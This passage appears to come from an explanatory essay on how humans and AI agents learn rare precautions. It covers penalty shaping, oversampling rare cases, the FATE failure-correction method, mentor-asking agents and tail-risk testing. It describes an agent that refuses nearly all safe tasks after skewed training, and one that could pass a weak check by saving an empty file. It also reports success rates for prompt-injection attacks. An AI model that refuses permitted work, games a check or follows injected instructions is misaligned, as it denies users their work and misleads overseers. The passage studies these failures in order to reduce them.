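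Suppose a person decides whether to make the copy by recalling eight earlier occasions on which they skipped it. With a 1 in 200 chance of an accident each time, they recall at least one accident only 4 percent of the time. Now suppose a supervisor notices 80 percent of the omissions and talks to the person for 3 minutes each time. The average penalty is 2.4 minutes per omission, about a quarter of the average 10 minutes per omission lost to accidents. But in 99.9 percent of samples of eight occasions, the recalled penalties average more than the 1 minute that the copy takes.

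Erev and Rodensky tried to increase the use of protective equipment in about a dozen Israeli factories in the early 2000s. Supervisors approached workers who broke a safety rule at least once a day, reminded them of the danger and recorded the violation. Workers with good records had a better chance of winning a lottery. Use of the equipment rose to about 90 percent almost immediately and stayed high for the two years of data collection. The workers already knew about the danger, so the rise more likely came from the new consequences than from new information, although other changes in the factories may have helped.

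In 2010, Erev and other colleagues published a field experiment comparing two ways of discouraging cheating in exams. Proctors at the Technion usually drew a seating map at the start. The map could serve as evidence for a severe punishment later, but drawing it kept them from watching the students. In seven courses, students took the exam in two rooms, and the proctors in one room put off drawing the map, which left them free to give early warnings. Students in that room reported less cheating in all seven courses, though these reports were impressions and the study did not count actual cheating.

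People react strongly to large, rare losses once they happen. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments with 841 participants in a simulated world like the one with the villages. More people left a region after a single large disaster than after repeated small ones, even though the overall risk was the same. This doesn't contradict the case for gentle enforcement, because it concerns what people do after a disaster, and most people who skip a precaution haven't yet experienced one.

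Developers can do the same for a reinforcement learning agent, as Shen did by penalizing broken rules. If they know the accident rate, they can give the agent a 10-minute penalty every time it skips a copy, instead of a 2,000-minute penalty for one skipped copy in 200. The average penalty is the same, so copying remains the best policy.

Some methods of rewarding intermediate steps would not help. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described extra rewards that provably leave the best policy unchanged. If the agent doesn't discount later rewards, these extras add up to the same total for every attempt at a task. A method like GRPO, which compares totals, would therefore still favor the attempts that skipped the copy and had no accident. If every copy earned a reward, an agent could pass a weak check by saving an empty file, so the check would have to restore the data from the copy.

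### Adding rare cases on purpose

A few minutes of practice in which targets are common can help people search for rare ones. Wolfe and colleagues had found that participants often missed rare tools in cluttered images. In 2007, they reported interrupting the search with short retraining periods in which many images contained a target and people learned immediately whether they were right. Afterwards, people kept to a better standard through long periods with few targets and no feedback.

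These people already knew what the targets looked like. The extra cases made them more willing to report one, so the practice changed their expectations more than their knowledge. Being more willing to report targets also produces more false alarms. Even when adding cases works, it doesn't prove that the learner had seen too few before.

Language models can become too cautious in the same way. Suppose a certain ambiguous command is five times as likely to appear in an irreversible task as in an ordinary one, and that in real use about 2.5 percent of tasks with that command are irreversible. If a developer makes half of the training tasks irreversible, a model that learns the frequencies in its data will estimate that 83 percent of tasks with that command are irreversible.

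This error is harmless for the backup copy, which is worth making whenever the probability of danger exceeds 0.05 percent. It matters when the precaution is more disruptive. For example, an agent that refuses to continue whenever the danger exceeds 20 percent would now refuse every task with that command, although more than 97 percent of them are safe. A developer who knows both sets of frequencies can correct the estimate. Irreversible tasks were as common as ordinary ones in the training data instead of 199 times rarer, so dividing the model's odds by 199 brings the estimated probability back to 2.5 percent.

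The added cases also have to differ from one another, since repeating the same few recordings hardly helped some of the robots.

### Training on an agent's own corrected failures

Developers can learn which training cases an agent needs by letting it fail in a safe environment. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) introduced FATE, a method that does this without expert demonstrations. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and software checks identify the failed attempts. For each failure, the same model receives the task, the failed attempt and the result of the check, then proposes several corrected attempts.

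Many of these proposals are bad, so the researchers reset the environment and run each one from the start. They discard those that refuse legitimate work, leave it unfinished or use the tools incorrectly. Of the rest, they drop any that another matches or beats on every measure. The model trains on the best of what is left, and the process repeats with its new failures.

The table shows how two rounds affected three sizes of the Qwen3 model. In the attacks, a third party had hidden instructions in material the agent read.

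| Model size | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed despite an attack | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 88.4% → 71.8% | 7.1% → 20.3% | 84.4% → 46.9% |
| 8 billion | 81.2% → 54.0% | 13.2% → 39.2% | 71.9% → 12.5% |
| 32 billion | 68.4% → 38.4% | 22.6% → 56.6% | 62.5% → 9.4% |

Needless refusals did not increase, and in five models from different developers they fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. The paper's main figures, such as a 33.5 percent reduction in successful attacks, match the gains over the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, although the abstract describes them as gains over strong competing methods. More than a third of the attacks still succeeded even against the largest model.

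The models produced the corrected attempts themselves, so they could already behave safely when someone pointed out the failure, but they didn't do so by default. That suggests a problem with the policy rather than missing knowledge, although the training also supplied many dangerous cases, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

In the routine version, a database agent would seldom have a failure to learn from unless the check counted every missing backup copy as a failure. To write that check, the developer would already have had to think of the precaution.

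### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent doesn't have to learn from accidents if it asks someone before it takes an unfamiliar step. Plaut, Zhu and Russell analyzed this mathematically in 2024. In their model, an agent faces one situation after another, and in each it can either act on its own or ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding a catastrophe. The agent's chance of never causing one is the product of these probabilities, so small risks add up. An agent that is 99.9 percent safe in each situation has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a catastrophe.

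They first show that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent must either keep asking in a fixed share of situations forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But when the policy belongs to a class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless, there is an algorithm that becomes nearly as safe as the mentor while asking in a smaller and smaller share of situations. It keeps a running guess of the mentor's policy, but follows the guess only if the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation. Otherwise it asks. Plaut and colleagues later extended the result to environments where an action can permanently change what happens afterwards.

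In the earlier example with 100 kinds of irreversible command, an agent would meet about 100 irreversible tasks among its first 20,000. It would ask the mentor about roughly 63 of them, because each would be the first of its kind, and in the other 37 it would repeat what the mentor had done before. In the next 20,000 tasks, it would ask only about 23 more times. The method even helps in the routine version, because a careful mentor makes the copy the first time the agent asks, so the agent doesn't have to lose data to learn why the copy matters.

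The guarantee assumes that using the mentor's action from one situation in a similar one adds little risk. Database commands can violate this assumption badly. A command to delete one order and a command to delete all orders may differ only in a short condition at the end. An agent that considers them similar will handle the second like the first, without asking the mentor.

The mentor also has to be right, and human helpers can be wrong, as when a remote worker misled a Waymo car about a school bus. The proof covers the number of questions but not the mentor's patience, and real users may start approving requests without reading them.

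### Testing for failures that a short trial would miss

Suppose a developer applies one of these remedies and then tests the agent on 1,000 random tasks. The agent now makes the copy in 98 percent of irreversible tasks, so it loses data in 1 task out of 10,000. The test has a 90 percent chance of showing no losses. An agent that had learned nothing would lose data about five times in such a test, so a result of no losses would tell the developer that the remedy helped, but not how much risk remains.

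Importance sampling, which Frank and colleagues used, also works for testing. If the developer makes half of the 1,000 test tasks irreversible, the agent will fail in about 10 of those 500. With the same weight of 0.01 as before, the estimated loss is 10 × 0.01 × 2,000 / 1,000, or 0.2 minutes per task, which is correct. But this works only for dangers the developer already knows about.

A small pilot test can help to find the danger when nobody knows where it lies. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for systems that an evaluator can restart at any step, such as a simulator or a series of language-model calls. The method first samples every step equally often and uses the results to calculate how much the uncertainty at each step affects the estimate of CVaR. It then takes most of its remaining samples at the steps with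 the largest effect.

The pilot can miss the decisive outcome. In a database task with ten steps, for example, one step might make a change that destroys data 1 time in 200. If the pilot tries each step 50 times, there is a 78 percent chance that no loss occurs at that step, and the method then rates the step as unimportant. If the method reserves a fifth of a budget of 10,000 trials to split equally among the steps, the dangerous step gets only 200 more trials, with a 63 percent chance of revealing a loss.

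As protection, Bourigault and colleagues propose an "anchored" version that averages these shares with the shares of time the system spends at each step. In the example, the dangerous step then gets 600 trials, and the chance of seeing a loss rises to 95 percent. With a large enough budget, the anchored version's average squared error is at most twice the lowest possible. That guarantee doesn't hold if the budget stays fixed while failures become rarer. Anchoring also helps little when the system seldom reaches the dangerous step.

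On a standard test in which an agent walks along a cliff, the unanchored method's squared error was 76 percent lower than that of complete runs with the same number of simulated steps. In a task where language models repeatedly reviewed answers to financial questions, the anchored version's squared error was lower by a factor of 2.4 to 3.4.

A special method for the tail isn't always necessary. The paper shows that when all failures fall within the worst fraction of outcomes being measured, CVaR is proportional to the average loss. For example, the database agent that never copies has a CVaR of 1,000 minutes, exactly 100 times its average loss.

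Both methods need to observe failures during the test, which could be dangerous outside a sandbox. Extremely rare failures may also not appear in the test at all. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that wrongly complies with one prompt in 100 million. A test with a million prompts would probably contain none of these, but ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred.

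An alternative is to extrapolate from near failures. In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed giving each test input a risk score, such as the probability that the model responds harmfully, converted to a suitable scale. Even if no response is harmful, the scores show how close the model came to producing one. Suppose 1 input in 10 scores above 2, 1 in 100 above 4 and 1 in 1,000 above 6. The score rises by 2 whenever inputs become ten times rarer, so the forecast for the worst input in a million is 12.

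This forecast works only if the line continues. The line usually breaks when users send a rare kind of input that the test lacked, and the forecast is then too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tested 11 language models on real prompts marked as toxic and scored the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all 11 models.

They responded by changing the model instead of the forecast. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large set that represented real use. They trained the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the small set to the large one, and allowed only changes that lowered a risk score. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the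 risk. The worst-case risk fell about as much with both methods. In a simple grid world with rare traps, the error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with ordinary reward training. On the toxic prompts, a milder version of the method reduced the error by a median factor of 3.3.

The model can learn to fail predictably on rare kinds of input only if the large training set includes them, so someone still has to collect them or think of them. A routine precaution requires no forecast, because the agent should make the copy in every task, and 100 ordinary tasks are enough to find out whether it usually does.
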